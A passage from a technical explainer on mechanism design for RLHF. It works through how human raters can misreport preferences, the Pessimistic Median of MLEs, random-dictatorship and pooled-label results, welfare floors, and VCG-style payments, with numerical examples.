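Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this problem to RLHF. In their model, every answer has d features, such as warmth and brevity, and every rater has a weight for each feature. The value a rater places on an answer is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the rater's weight for it. A rater with weights of 2 for warmth and −1 for brevity values an answer with warmth 0.5 and brevity 0.2 at 0.8. Each of the k raters labels n comparisons that the developer chose in advance, with the usual Bradley-Terry noise.

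A rater misreports by clicking as someone with different weights would, so she can exaggerate even if nobody asks how strongly she feels. If her preference gap is 1, she would honestly click her preferred answer 73% of the time. If she clicks it 98% of the time instead, she looks like someone with a gap of 4.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods can be manipulated. Pessimistic Social Welfare chooses the model with the highest total utility under cautious estimates, while MaxMin-RLHF maximises the utility of the worst-off rater. Suppose answer A has accuracy 0.5 and warmth 0.5, and answer B has accuracy 0.75 and no warmth. Rater 1 cares only about accuracy, with a weight of 1, so she values A at 0.5 and B at 0.75.

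- **Total utility.** Rater 2 cares only about warmth, also with a weight of 1. A has a total of 1 and B has 0.75, so A wins. If rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth, with a weight of −1, her apparent value for A falls to 0. The totals become 0.5 and 0.75, and B wins.
- **Worst-off rater.** Rater 2 now gives both features a weight of 0.5. The lower of the two raters' values is 0.5 for A and 0.375 for B, so A wins. With the same lie, the lower value for A becomes 0, and B wins.

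Another example shows how much damage one rater can do. Suppose four raters care only about accuracy and a fifth cares only about flattery, each with a weight of 1. The method accepts weights up to 4. Answer A has an accuracy of almost exactly 1 and none of the other features. Answer B has no accuracy, a tiny amount of flattery (0.01) and a large amount of a third feature that no rater cares about, such as bullet points. If everyone is honest, A wins with an average value of 0.8.

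The fifth rater pretends to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 4. This makes her apparent value for B almost 4, and the features are chosen so that this slightly exceeds the other four raters' combined value for A. B wins, and average welfare falls from 0.8 to 0.002, while the fifth rater gains only 0.01. Exaggerating her taste for flattery wouldn't have worked because B contains so little of it, but B has many bullet points, and no honest rater has a reason to object to them.

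The attack works only if the method accepts weights much larger than those of the honest raters. If no weight could exceed 1, the fifth rater could add only about 1 to B's total, against almost 4 for A. So a cap close to honest raters' usual weights would prevent this attack, but not the lies in the two-rater examples, where no weight is larger than 1.

### The cost of full strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method with k raters has a worst-case welfare loss of at least (k − 1) / k, on a scale where the best achievable welfare is about 1. This minimum is 80% with five raters and 99% with 100, and collecting more labels doesn't reduce it.

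The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. As Kube and Puppe (2009) summarise it, when there are at least three alternatives and voters can have any preferences, the only strategyproof voting rule is dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins.

The theorem applies to RLHF in the case of a single prompt with at least four possible answers, each with a feature that no other answer has. Raters can then rank the answers in any order, depending on their weights. A strategyproof RLHF method would also be a strategyproof way to vote on these answers, so it must either follow one particular rater or only ever choose between two particular answers. Both can produce very bad results.

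Suppose the method always picks rater 1's favourite answer. Rater 1 values A at 1 and B at 0.99, while four other raters value A at 0 and B at 1. The method returns A, which has an average value of 0.2, although B's average is 0.998. A method that only ever chooses between A and B can return an answer that all five raters consider nearly worthless, even when they all love a third answer.

Picking a rater at random and returning her favourite is strategyproof, since nobody gains by naming anything else, but in the worst case it returns something most raters value very little. Suppose five raters have five different favourites, each worth 1 to one rater and almost nothing to the others, and everyone values the same second choice at 0.99. Whichever favourite is picked has an average value of about 0.2, while the second choice has an average value of 0.99.

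The bound doesn't predict the loss in a typical pool. If 90% of raters share a favourite, for example, the lottery returns it 90% of the time. But a developer who wants both honesty and high welfare still has to rule out some of the situations the theorem allows, or accept that raters can gain a little by lying.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs, line by line

Kleine Buening and colleagues do both. Their algorithm is called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's clicks most probable. It has five steps:

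1. Compute the MLE for each rater separately, using only her own comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that contains all the weights reasonably consistent with her clicks. The region gets smaller with more labels and is wider for features that her comparisons rarely tested.
3. Take one set of weights from each rater's region and find the median weight for each feature. Doing this for every combination gives a set of possible medians.
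4. Score each model that training could produce by its value under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Return the model with the highest score.

Suppose three raters have estimated weights of 2, 1 and −1 for warmth, and −1, 0.5 and 3 for brevity. The medians are 1 and 0.5. If each weight could be off by 0.3 in either direction, the median is between 0.7 and 1.3 for warmth and between 0.2 and 0.8 for brevity. Both ranges are positive, so the algorithm makes the model as warm and as brief as possible.

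With a quarter as many labels, the uncertainty doubles to 0.6, and the median for brevity could be anywhere from −0.1 to 1.1. Either more or less brevity could now be a mistake, so the algorithm is pessimistic and leaves brevity at a neutral level of 0.

If the third rater reports a weight of −10 for warmth instead of −1, the mean turns negative, but the median is still 1.

To see why honesty is the best strategy, suppose the developer knows the reported weights exactly and can adjust each feature independently. The algorithm sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative, which amounts to a majority vote. A rater who wants more warmth already gets it if she is in the majority. If she is in the minority, reporting a larger positive weight doesn't change the result, and reporting a negative weight only helps the other side.

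This is a serious drawback for a developer who wants strong preferences to count for more, because two raters who would slightly prefer less warmth outvote one who badly wants more. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that ordinary RLHF also approaches a strategyproof rule when raters can misreport only the direction of their preferences, not the strength.

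In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights from noisy clicks, which brings back a small incentive to lie. For example, a rater might have a weight of 0.2 for warmth and see 100 comparisons in which one answer is warmer by 1 and otherwise identical. She has a 55% chance of clicking the warmer answer each time, so there is about a one in seven chance that she clicks it fewer than 50 times and appears to prefer less warmth. She can avoid this risk by always clicking the warmer answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that exaggerating in the true direction does no harm, because it only makes that direction clearer, and they prove the same bound on lost welfare for raters who do it. But the exaggerated labels would mislead the developer if they were later used to measure how strong raters' preferences are.

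### What the bounds mean for a rating project

With probability at least 1 − δ, the most a rater can gain by lying is a constant times

κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where κ measures how well her comparisons cover the features. The number of raters, k, hardly matters because it appears only inside a logarithm. The number of labels per rater, n, matters much more. With 10 features and 1,000 labels per rater, √(d/n) is 0.1, and with 4,000 labels it is 0.05.

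Real reward models have far more features. Mistral-7B, the model in Whitfill and Slocum's simulation, represents each piece of text internally with 4,096 numbers. If each number counts as a feature, getting √(d/n) down to 0.1 takes about 410,000 labels from every rater. The constant can also be large, because it includes a factor of 2 + e^V + e^−V, where V is the largest value an answer can have. That factor is about 5 when V is 1 and 150 when V is 5, since it is hard to infer the size of large gaps from clicks.

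For lost welfare, the bound is the sum of two parts, each multiplied by a constant:

√(d × log(k/δ) / k) + k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

The part without n accounts for the difference between the median and the mean. The part with n accounts for errors in the estimated weights. κ* measures how well the raters' comparisons cover the best model's features. The table gives rough figures for 10 features, leaving out the constants, the logarithms and κ*.

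| Raters | Loss from using the median, √(d/k) | Labels per rater to reduce estimation loss to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 10 million |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 billion |

No rater could provide that many labels, but the bound is an upper limit, so the true loss may be far smaller. The proof introduces the factor k by replacing the raters' estimates one at a time and adding up the possible changes to the median. A sharper proof might remove this factor, because if no individual weight changes by more than 0.1, the median can't either. The bound also gets worse as more raters with identical preferences join, although there is no obvious reason they would make the model worse.

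The claim that the median approaches the mean as the number of raters grows has a more serious problem. Suppose 60% of raters have a weight of −1 for some feature and 40% have a weight of 3. The mean is 0.6 and the median is −1, however many raters there are. If the feature can range from −1 to 1, the algorithm sets it to −1 and average welfare is −0.6, when setting it to 1 would have given 0.6. The proof in effect assumes that fewer than half the raters are far from the mean on the same side, which is true of symmetric distributions but not of this one. The algorithm therefore approaches the best model only if the raters' median and mean weights are close. It can fail badly when a minority cares much more than the majority, which is when knowing the strength of preferences would be most useful.

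### Independent features and full coverage

The guarantees also depend on training being able to set the average level of each feature independently, which Kleine Buening and colleagues call the hyperrectangle assumption. If warmth and brevity can each range from −1 to 1, training must be able to produce a model with any combination of the two, such as warmth at 1 and brevity at −1.

This assumption excludes the example behind the (k − 1) / k bound. In that example, each answer to a prompt has its own feature, whose level is the probability that the model gives that answer. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the model can't raise one without lowering another. Many features of real answers conflict in a similar way. A warm reply that also explains the law takes more words than one that does neither, and the penalty for drifting from the original model makes it harder to push every feature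 to an extreme at once.

Puppe and Rollmann give an example of how the median can fail when choices depend on each other. Five people divide 100 units of money among three projects and submit these proposals:

| Person | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| 4 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 60 |

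The medians add up to only 80, so the rule scales them up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. If person 1 instead proposes 35, 35 and 30, the medians become 10, 10 and 30, which scale up to 20, 20 and 60, exactly the split person 1 wanted. Much the same constraint applies when a model has to divide a 300-word answer between explanation, sympathy and practical steps.

In Puppe and Rollmann's experiment, none of the participants who could have gained from this kind of lie found it. So a median may work better in practice than the theory guarantees, at least until raters have had time to study the rule.

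Coverage is easier for a developer to control. Suppose a model can set warmth and brevity each anywhere from −1 to 1, and the two answers in every comparison differ by 1 in each feature, with the directions varying independently. Then κ is about 1.4. If the answers differ in brevity in only one comparison in 100, κ is about 10, and the rater needs about 50 times as many labels for the same guarantee. If they never differ in brevity, the labels contain no information about how she values it.

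Standard results in RLHF theory require the data to cover only the features of the best model. The result from Kleine Buening and colleagues requires every rater's data to cover all reachable models, because a lie could lead training to any of them. This requirement is hard to meet when a project assigns medical prompts to doctors and legal prompts to lawyers. If the developer only wants honesty to be an approximate equilibrium, the data only needs to cover the model that honest reports would produce.

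The evidence for the algorithm is entirely theoretical. The preprint contains no experiments, and the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, mentions none. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave non-linear rewards and more restricted sets of models to future work, and both would matter for a large language model.

### Strategic raters and saboteurs

Research on adversarial corruption deals with a different threat from strategic raters. It usually assumes that an attacker has altered a certain share of the data, perhaps 5% of the labels, and examines how well a method can still perform. The attacker may want to do as much damage as possible, whereas a strategic rater wants a model she likes and lies only if it helps her. However, every rater in the pool may be strategic at once.

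A method that tolerates 5% bad labels may fail if all raters exaggerate a little. A strategyproof method removes the motive to lie for raters who care about the model's behaviour, but not for a rater paid by a competitor to ruin the model. The median gives some protection against both exaggeration and sabotage. If five of 101 raters report enormous weights, the median is still near the middle of the honest raters' reports.

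No published study appears to have measured whether people hired to rate AI outputs misreport strategically. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) argues that raters can gain by misreporting when RLHF pools their comparisons in the usual way, but this argument doesn't show that raters actually misreport.

The closest evidence comes from people who knew that an AI system would learn from their choices. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. In the first experiment, 110 people were told that their responses would train an AI system they would meet in a later session, and 103 others were not told about any training. The people training the system rejected more offers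 of $1 to $3 than the others did, but the two groups responded similarly to offers of $4 to $6. In a second experiment, people behaved the same way when only others would meet the system they had trained.

Participants received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round out of 24, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents. But later work by Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found the same effect across five experiments. People who had trained the system kept behaving this way after learning that their responses would no longer train anything. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from WashU, the researchers' university.

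It is debatable whether this is misreporting. The extra rejections mislead a developer who wants to predict which offers people would normally accept, but they may be more honest than ordinary choices if the developer wants to know how people think an AI system should behave.

Outside the laboratory, people sometimes try to influence algorithms for their own benefit. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an online experiment and survey in which people changed their behaviour to get better recommendations, including older participants, who might be expected to be less aware of the algorithm. But they would see the recommendations themselves, whereas a paid rater may never use the model she helps to train. Treiman and colleagues also mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users deliberately taught it to be offensive, which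 was closer to sabotage than to strategic rating, and it went offline within 16 hours.

A developer could adapt Treiman and colleagues' design to test for strategic rating. The developer would randomly split raters into two groups, truthfully telling one that its labels will train a model and the other that its labels will only evaluate one. If the first group gave more extreme or one-sided labels on the same comparisons, the difference would directly estimate how much raters change their answers to influence training.

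## Deciding each comparison by votes that ignore intensity

Raters can't gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel if the developer ignores intensity. The median rule already ignores it when the developer knows the raters' weights exactly, because the rule amounts to a majority vote on each feature. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues instead study votes on individual choices between answers. They still assume that a rater's value for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, but they let raters report their weights directly, so the weights don't have to be estimated from noisy clicks.

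### A model's impact on each rater

A query here means a prompt with two possible answers, A and B, between which the finished model has to choose. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure a rater's welfare relative to a model that tosses a coin every time:

welfare = average over queries of (her gap in favour of A) × (chance that the model picks A − ½)

The model's impact vector has one number for each feature:

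impact = average over queries of (A's features − B's features) × (chance that the model picks A − ½)

A rater's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by her weight for that feature. Suppose a model receives two queries equally often. In the first, A is warmer than B by 2 but less brief by 1, and the model picks A 90% of the time. In the second, A is less warm by 1 but briefer by 2, and the model picks A 80% of the time. The impact on warmth is (0.4 × 2 − 0.3 × 1) / 2, or 0.25, and the impact on brevity is (−0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2) / 2, or 0.1. A rater with weights of 2 for warmth and −1 for brevity has a welfare of 2 × 0.25 − 0.1, or 0.4. Her gaps on the two queries are 5 and −4, so calculating her welfare query by query also gives (0.4 × 5 − 0.3 × 4) / 2, or 0.4.

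Welfare is therefore linear in the impact. It isn't linear in the model's own weights, because doubling them would raise the chance of A in the first query only from 90% to 99%. Two models with the same impact are equally good for every rater, even if they answer individual queries differently.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the possible impacts form a convex set, so any blend of two possible impacts is also possible. Each impact strictly inside this set comes from exactly one choice of model weights, ignoring weights that make no difference to the queries. To reach a corner, a model would have to always make the same choice on a given query, such as a particular rater's preferred answer. Models can only approach the corners because Bradley-Terry probabilities never reach 100%.

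### Voting on one query at a time

Under voting by issues, each rater's weights determine which answer she votes for on every query, and the developer converts the votes into a probability of picking answer A. The rule for doing this can differ between queries, but an extra vote for A must never make A less likely, and an answer that gets every vote must always be picked. Majority voting meets both conditions, as does picking A only if it gets at least two thirds of the votes.

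Such a rule is strategyproof because a rater's welfare is an average over queries and her vote on a query affects only that query. Voting for the answer she prefers can't make it less likely, and claiming a stronger preference doesn't change her vote. Reporting her weights honestly therefore gives her the best vote on every query. The rule is also unanimous, meaning that if all raters have the same preferences, they get the model they like best.

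Strategyproof rules in general have a similar structure. Suppose three raters decide two queries by majority, and the other two agree on the first query but split on the second. The third rater then has a menu of two models that differ only on the second query, and voting honestly gets her the one she prefers. Wojtowicz and colleagues show, following earlier work, that a rule is strategyproof exactly when the other raters' reports fix each rater's menu and she always receives her favourite model on it. Nobody has an explicit list of all such rules, even for simpler problems.

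In practice, one set of weights determines all of a model's answers, so a developer can't settle each query separately. With linear preferences, this doesn't undermine the incentives, because a single model can match the impact of any set of votes or come arbitrarily close to it.

But the features have to capture what raters care about. In the earlier quota example, a rater wanted a warm answer about a bereavement and a brief one about a coding error, but the reward model had only one weight for warmth. No single weight describes her preferences, so she could still gain by voting for the warmer coding answer. To restore the guarantee, the developer would need separate features for warmth in answers to personal questions and to technical ones.

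### Answering as a randomly drawn rater would

The earlier lottery, which gives one randomly drawn rater her favourite, is called a random dictatorship. Drawing a new rater for each query and answering as she would gives everyone the same expected welfare. This is a special case of voting by issues, in which the chance of picking A equals A's share of the votes. If six of ten raters prefer A, the model picks A 60% of the time.

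Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can have the same impact as the lottery. This avoids training a separate model for each rater and switching between them at random, which would be expensive with thousands of raters. The proof works because the lottery's impact is an average of the raters' ideal impacts and so lies within the convex set. The match is exact unless the average falls on the edge of the set, as when all raters agree on everything. In that case, a model can only come close.

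For example, suppose six raters give warmth and brevity a weight of 1 each, and four give each a weight of −1. Three queries are equally common. A is warmer by 1 on the first, briefer by 1 on the second, and both on the third. The lottery would pick A 60% of the time on each query.

| Query | Majority rater's gap | Chance of A, lottery | Chance of A, single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is warmer | 1 | 60% | 57% |
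| A is briefer | 1 | 60% | 57% |
| A is both | 2 | 60% | 63% |

No single model can pick A 60% of the time in all three, because a preference for both features together has to be stronger than a preference for either alone. But the lottery and the single model still produce the same welfare. Over the three queries, a rater in the majority gains 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4 from the lottery and 0.07 + 0.07 + 0.26 = 0.4 from the single model, and a rater in the minority loses 0.4 under either.

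The developer can give some raters a higher chance of selection, but must fix the chances before seeing any reports. Otherwise a rater might misreport to improve her chances. Raters don't need to know the chances.

### What ignoring strength can cost

Suppose ten raters vote on one query. Nine each have a gap of 0.1 in favour of A, and the tenth has a gap of 9 in favour of B. The net gap is 8.1 in favour of B, so the best model always picks B.

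| Rule | Chance of A | Each of the nine | The tenth | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total value | 0% | −0.05 | +4.5 | +4.05 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random rater | 90% | +0.04 | −3.6 | −3.24 |
| Majority vote | 100% | +0.05 | −4.5 | −4.05 |

Majority voting and following a random rater are both strategyproof, but both do worse than the coin toss. Following a random rater loses less because the tenth rater still gets her way 10% of the time.

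A developer who knew about the tenth rater could give her a higher chance of selection, but this wouldn't protect against other sets of preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, for any fixed chances, there are preferences for which a random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare, so its distortion is unbounded. The theorem requires only that models can differ in at least two independent ways and that the developer counts more than one person's welfare.

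The proof uses a group whose strong preferences cancel out. Suppose one rater has a weight of 9 for warmth, nine have a weight of −1, and all ten have a weight of 0.01 for accuracy. In the first query, answer A is both warmer and more accurate than B by 1. In the second, A is warmer by 1 but less accurate by 1. The warmth weights add up to 0, so the best model always picks the more accurate answer, which gains the group 0.05 per query over a coin flip. But every rater decides by warmth, so a randomly chosen rater picks A 10% of the time in both queries. The group then loses as much on the first query as it gains on the second, for a total gain of 0.

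The best possible welfare in this second example is only 0.1, so losing all of it matters little. The first example is more worrying for a developer, because the tenth rater loses a lot for almost no benefit to the others.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the loss can't exceed the width of the set of possible impacts multiplied by the average distance between a rater's weights and the group's average weights. A random dictatorship is therefore nearly optimal if raters want similar things.

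### Pooled labels as votes

Standard RLHF pools everyone's labels without recording who gave them, and fits the reward model until its choices match the raters' choices on average along every feature. Wojtowicz and colleagues use this match to prove that the resulting model has the same impact as picking a random rater for each query and choosing as that rater would, if training and deployment queries come in the same mix. They assume that the deployed model chooses A as often as the fitted scores imply. If 60% of raters prefer A and a developer trains harder on the scores, with a β of 5, the model would choose A about 88% of the time, which is closer to a majority vote.

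Suppose first that raters make no random errors, so that anyone who prefers A, however slightly, always clicks A. The labels then contain only votes, and pooled RLHF is strategyproof. If every rater also labels the same share of each query's comparisons, the result is a random dictatorship.

With Bradley-Terry noise, how often a rater clicks A also reflects how strongly she prefers it, so she can pull the model further towards A by clicking A more consistently than she honestly would. Exaggerating more always helps her a little more, so no level of exaggeration is optimal.

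In the ten-rater example, honest noisy labels protect the tenth rater. Each of the other nine clicks A 52.5% of the time and the tenth almost never does, so the pooled share for A is 47.2% and total welfare is 0.22, which is far below 4.05 but better than a coin toss. If the nine always click A instead, its share rises to 90% and total welfare falls to −3.24. Each of the nine gains less than 0.005 in her own welfare by doing this, whatever the others do. If every rater exaggerates to the limit, pooling becomes the random-rater rule and loses the information about how strong preferences are.

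It is unclear whether raters would go to this trouble for so little gain. In the first version of their paper, from August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote that misreporting wasn't yet a major problem for chatbots, but they expected it to matter more as algorithms make decisions that people openly contest.

Weighting the labels by rater could also recover the strengths of the raters' preferences. In the ten-rater example, the average gap is 0.81 in favour of B, which corresponds to picking A 31% of the time. The developer would get that figure by giving the tenth rater's labels 41% of the total weight instead of 10%. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that suitable weights can always reproduce the raters' average preferences, while equal weights generally can't, no matter how the developer selects the queries. But to set the weights, the developer has to know who cares most, which gives raters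 a reason to exaggerate again.

### Why the lower bound still holds

So many strategyproof rules can exist, even though Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any such rule can lose (k − 1) / k of the best welfare, because the two papers allow different preferences. The proof of the lower bound uses one prompt with several answers, which raters can rank in any order. With two queries, a model can pick A twice, B twice, or one of each in either order. A rater who most wants A both times must like B both times least. Only 8 of the 24 possible rankings of these four models can occur, so the theorem behind the lower bound doesn't apply.

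This advantage depends on each query having only two answers. A language model can produce an enormous number of replies, and the older theorem applies again once raters can freely rank three or more of them.

The papers also measure welfare from different starting points. Suppose each of the ten raters values her less preferred answer at 0. Always picking B is then worth 9 in total. Following a random rater is worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.71, which is 19% of the best total. A coin toss is worth 4.95, and subtracting that from 9 and 1.71 gives the earlier 4.05 and −3.24.

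If nobody values any answer below 0, picking one of k raters with equal probability and choosing her favourite answer guarantees an expected total value of at least 1/k of the best possible, since each rater gets her favourite at least 1/k of the time. Given the lower bound, no strategyproof rule can guarantee a larger share. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a coin toss, and under that measure the rule has no such guarantee.

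| Result | Preferences and models | Worst-case welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Raters can rank several answers in any order | No strategyproof rule guarantees more than 1/k of the best |
| Median rule | Linear preferences; training can set each feature independently | Close to the best only if median and mean weights are close |
| Random rater | Linear preferences; two answers per query | No positive share of the best gain over a coin toss |

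If the two answers in every query differ in only one feature, voting by issues (a majority vote on each query) gives the same result as the median rule (the median weight for each feature). Voting by issues also works when answers differ in several features, but it needs accurate weights, whereas the median algorithm accounts for errors in estimating them.

### Tests on four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied these rules to people's past choices in four areas: which patient should get a kidney, which organisation should receive donated food, whom to save in a trolley problem (the Moral Machine dataset), and which reply from a language model is better. The language model data, called Community Alignment, has over 200,000 judgments from five countries. The researchers kept the 2,387 raters with at least 20 responses and described the replies by 15 features. The food data came from only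 19 people.

The researchers calculated what each rule would do, because nobody in these datasets voted on a model. To do this, they estimated each person's weights from their choices and treated the recorded comparisons as the queries. The table shows how much of the best possible welfare a random dictatorship lost when everyone had an equal chance of selection. The majority margin is the average difference between the shares of people who preferred each answer, so a margin of 60 points corresponds to an 80–20 split.

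| Dataset | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Food donation | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 41 points |

The loss was larger where people disagreed more, but much of it may come from the lottery rather than from ignoring how strongly people felt. If everyone cared equally and every query split 80–20, a random dictatorship would lose 40% of the best possible welfare, while a majority vote would lose none. The comparison didn't include a majority vote, so it doesn't show how much welfare a developer would lose by ignoring strength of preference alone.

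The estimated weights are also uncertain. They predicted 74.5% of the choices the researchers had held back on Community Alignment, but only 60.1% on a sample of 200 people from Moral Machine. Errors in the weights can look like disagreement, which may have inflated the loss on Moral Machine. Allowing for some non-linear preferences made little difference. Where preferences were non-linear in this way, treating them as linear reduced welfare by 0.9% to 4.0%.

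The random dictatorship, pooled RLHF and even the model that maximised total welfare each left some Community Alignment raters worse off than a coin toss would have. A rater whose preferences run against the average will lose under the welfare-maximising model, however accurately the developer measures those preferences. When people's choices contained little noise, welfare varied least between raters under the random dictatorship, although its average was lower.

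### Setting a floor under each rater's welfare

A developer can protect raters by maximising total welfare while letting no rater's welfare fall below a chosen floor. Because welfare is linear in the impact, this is a linear programming problem, which standard software can solve. The solution amounts to giving extra weight to raters who would otherwise fall below the floor.

In the ten-rater example, a floor of 0 forces the model to toss a coin, since any other choice leaves somebody worse off. With a floor of −0.02, the model can pick B 70% of the time, and total welfare is 1.62. Each of the nine then counts ten times as much as before. Compared with always picking B, this floor leaves each of them 0.03 better off and the tenth rater 2.7 worse off. Floors usually reduce total welfare less when there are many queries, because the model can offset a rater's losses on some with gains on others.

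Wojtowicz and colleagues found that, on the Community Alignment dataset, floors kept every rater's welfare at or above the chosen level, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. They plot this decline without stating its size. A small number of raters accounted for most of it, and everyone else would have been better off if those raters had not taken part.

The choice of floor also affects whether raters gain by exaggerating. If the nine raters claim gaps of 1 instead of 0.1, a floor of −0.02 forces the model to pick A at least 48% of the time, and each of them actually loses only 0.002. Setting each rater's floor as a share of her own best possible welfare would remove this benefit, because exaggerating a gap would lower the floor in proportion. But the developer would still maximise the total of the reported gaps, so if the nine claimed gaps of more than 1 each, the model would favour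 A.

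## Charging raters for influence and paying them for honest work

Majority votes and lotteries keep raters honest by ignoring how strongly they feel. Payments can also keep raters honest while letting strong preferences count, but the right payment depends on what a rater wants. A rater who cares how the model behaves would pay to change it, so the developer can charge for influence. If a rater cares only about the fee, careful work has to earn them more than guessing.

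### Paying for the loss others suffer

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) charge, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973, makes each person pay for the loss their report causes everyone else. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara are choosing between answers A and B, and each reports how many dollars more A is worth to them than B. Ana reports $5, Ben $2 and Cara −$4. The total is $3, so A wins.

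| Person | Value of A over B | What the other two would choose | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $5 | B, by $2 | $2 |
| Ben | $2 | A, by $1 | $0 |
| Cara | −$4 | A, by $7 | $0 |

Only Ana changes the result, and the change leaves the other two worse off by $2 in total, so she pays $2. She would still pay $2 if she claimed $50 instead of $5. If she claimed $1, she would avoid the charge but lose a result worth $5 to her. If Cara claimed −$8, B would win, but she would pay $7 for a result worth $4 to her.

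In general, a person ends up with their own value plus everybody else's, minus an amount that their report can't affect. They therefore want the option with the highest total value, and an honest report leads the developer to choose it. The rule is therefore strategyproof without sacrificing welfare. The lower bound that Kleine Buening and colleagues proved doesn't apply here because it is for rules without payments.

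The developer has to be careful about what it does with the $2. If the developer split each charge equally between the other two people, Cara would receive $1. But by claiming −$6, she could raise Ana's charge to $4 and Ben's to $1 without changing the winner, and collect $2.50.

### Charging groups that share a model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the charge to groups that share the cost of further training a model, such as departments of one company or hospitals in the same city. Each group reports its size and a reward model that scores every answer between 0 and 1. The provider trains the model to maximise the groups' total value minus a penalty for drifting from the original model.

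Without charges, a group can gain by lying if it values some answers more than others and none at exactly 0. It can do this by understating the value of its least favourite answer, whatever the other groups report. For groups that value some answer at 0, Sun and colleagues give a separate condition under which lying helps, and argue that it will usually hold.

For example, suppose two one-person groups share a model that originally gave A and B equally often. Group 1 values A at 1 and B at 0.5, group 2 values them the other way round, and β is 1.

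| Group 1's reported value for B | Chance of A | Group 1's true value | Charge | Value after charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 50% | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 62% | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.69 |

To find the charge, the provider works out how well group 2 would do, after the drift penalty, with a model trained for it alone. The result is 0.78, compared with 0.75 under the honest reports and 0.66 under the lie.

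Sun and colleagues prove that, under this charge, a group always does best by reporting its size and preferences honestly, and that no honest group pays more than the model is worth to it. The proof requires the training objective to be a sum over groups, so it doesn't cover Nash welfare or maximising the worst-off group's utility. If the scores used in training differ from the reported scores by at most 0.05, a group can gain at most 0.1 per member by lying.

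The main drawback is the extra computation, because each group's charge requires training the model again without that group. With ten groups, the provider would train 11 models. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing against checkpoints saved during the main training run, which requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee. Their other suggestion is to stop the extra runs early, which preserves honesty but can make some charges negative.

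They tested the charge with Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023, and two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Without charges, a group gained by exaggerating either its size or its differences from the other group, but with charges it did best by being honest. The result with charges was almost guaranteed, because the provider chose the best model from a fixed set of blends, where the theory applies exactly. The result without charges is more informative, because it shows that simple lies can work on a real model.

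### Charges based on comparisons

A person may not be able to write down a complete reward model, so Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, learn each participant's values from comparisons. In their example, a grid operator pays households to shift their electricity use. The operator chooses informative pairs of options, asks each household which it prefers, and estimates each household's costs with a Bradley-Terry model. It uses these estimates to pick the plan with the lowest total cost and to calculate VCG payments.

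Each household's payment should equal the cost its participation saves the others. The printed formula compares the chosen plan with all feasible plans instead of only those that leave the household out. As written, it would make every payment zero or negative, which contradicts the guarantee that honest households lose almost nothing. Both versions give households the same incentive to be honest.

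With d features and K comparisons per household, the most a household can gain by lying is roughly proportional to d / √K. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing this to 0.1 takes 10,000 comparisons per household with 10 features and about 1.7 billion with 4,096 features. The proof assumes that costs are a weighted sum of known features and that the operator knows how noisy each household's choices are.

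In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons per household, the largest gain from misreporting was 0.03 under VCG, but it reached 0.22 when the operator paid each household its estimated cost. The simulation tested only four sizes of misreport and involved no real people. Landolt and colleagues warn that VCG payments may not balance, so the planner can lose money.

### Wealth, collusion and wages

Dollar values depend on how much money people have. If Ana earns $50 an hour, Ben $20 and Cara $10, then Ana's $5 and Ben's $2 are each worth six minutes of work, while Cara's $4 is worth 24. By working time, B should have won. Equal credit budgets avoid this problem but hide who cares more overall.

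Collusion is easier here than under quadratic voting. Suppose two people each prefer B by $1 and a third prefers A by $10. If the first two each claim $20, B wins by $30. B would still win by $10 if either one were removed, so neither pays anything, whereas quadratic voting would have charged them for their votes. One person with two accounts could do the same.

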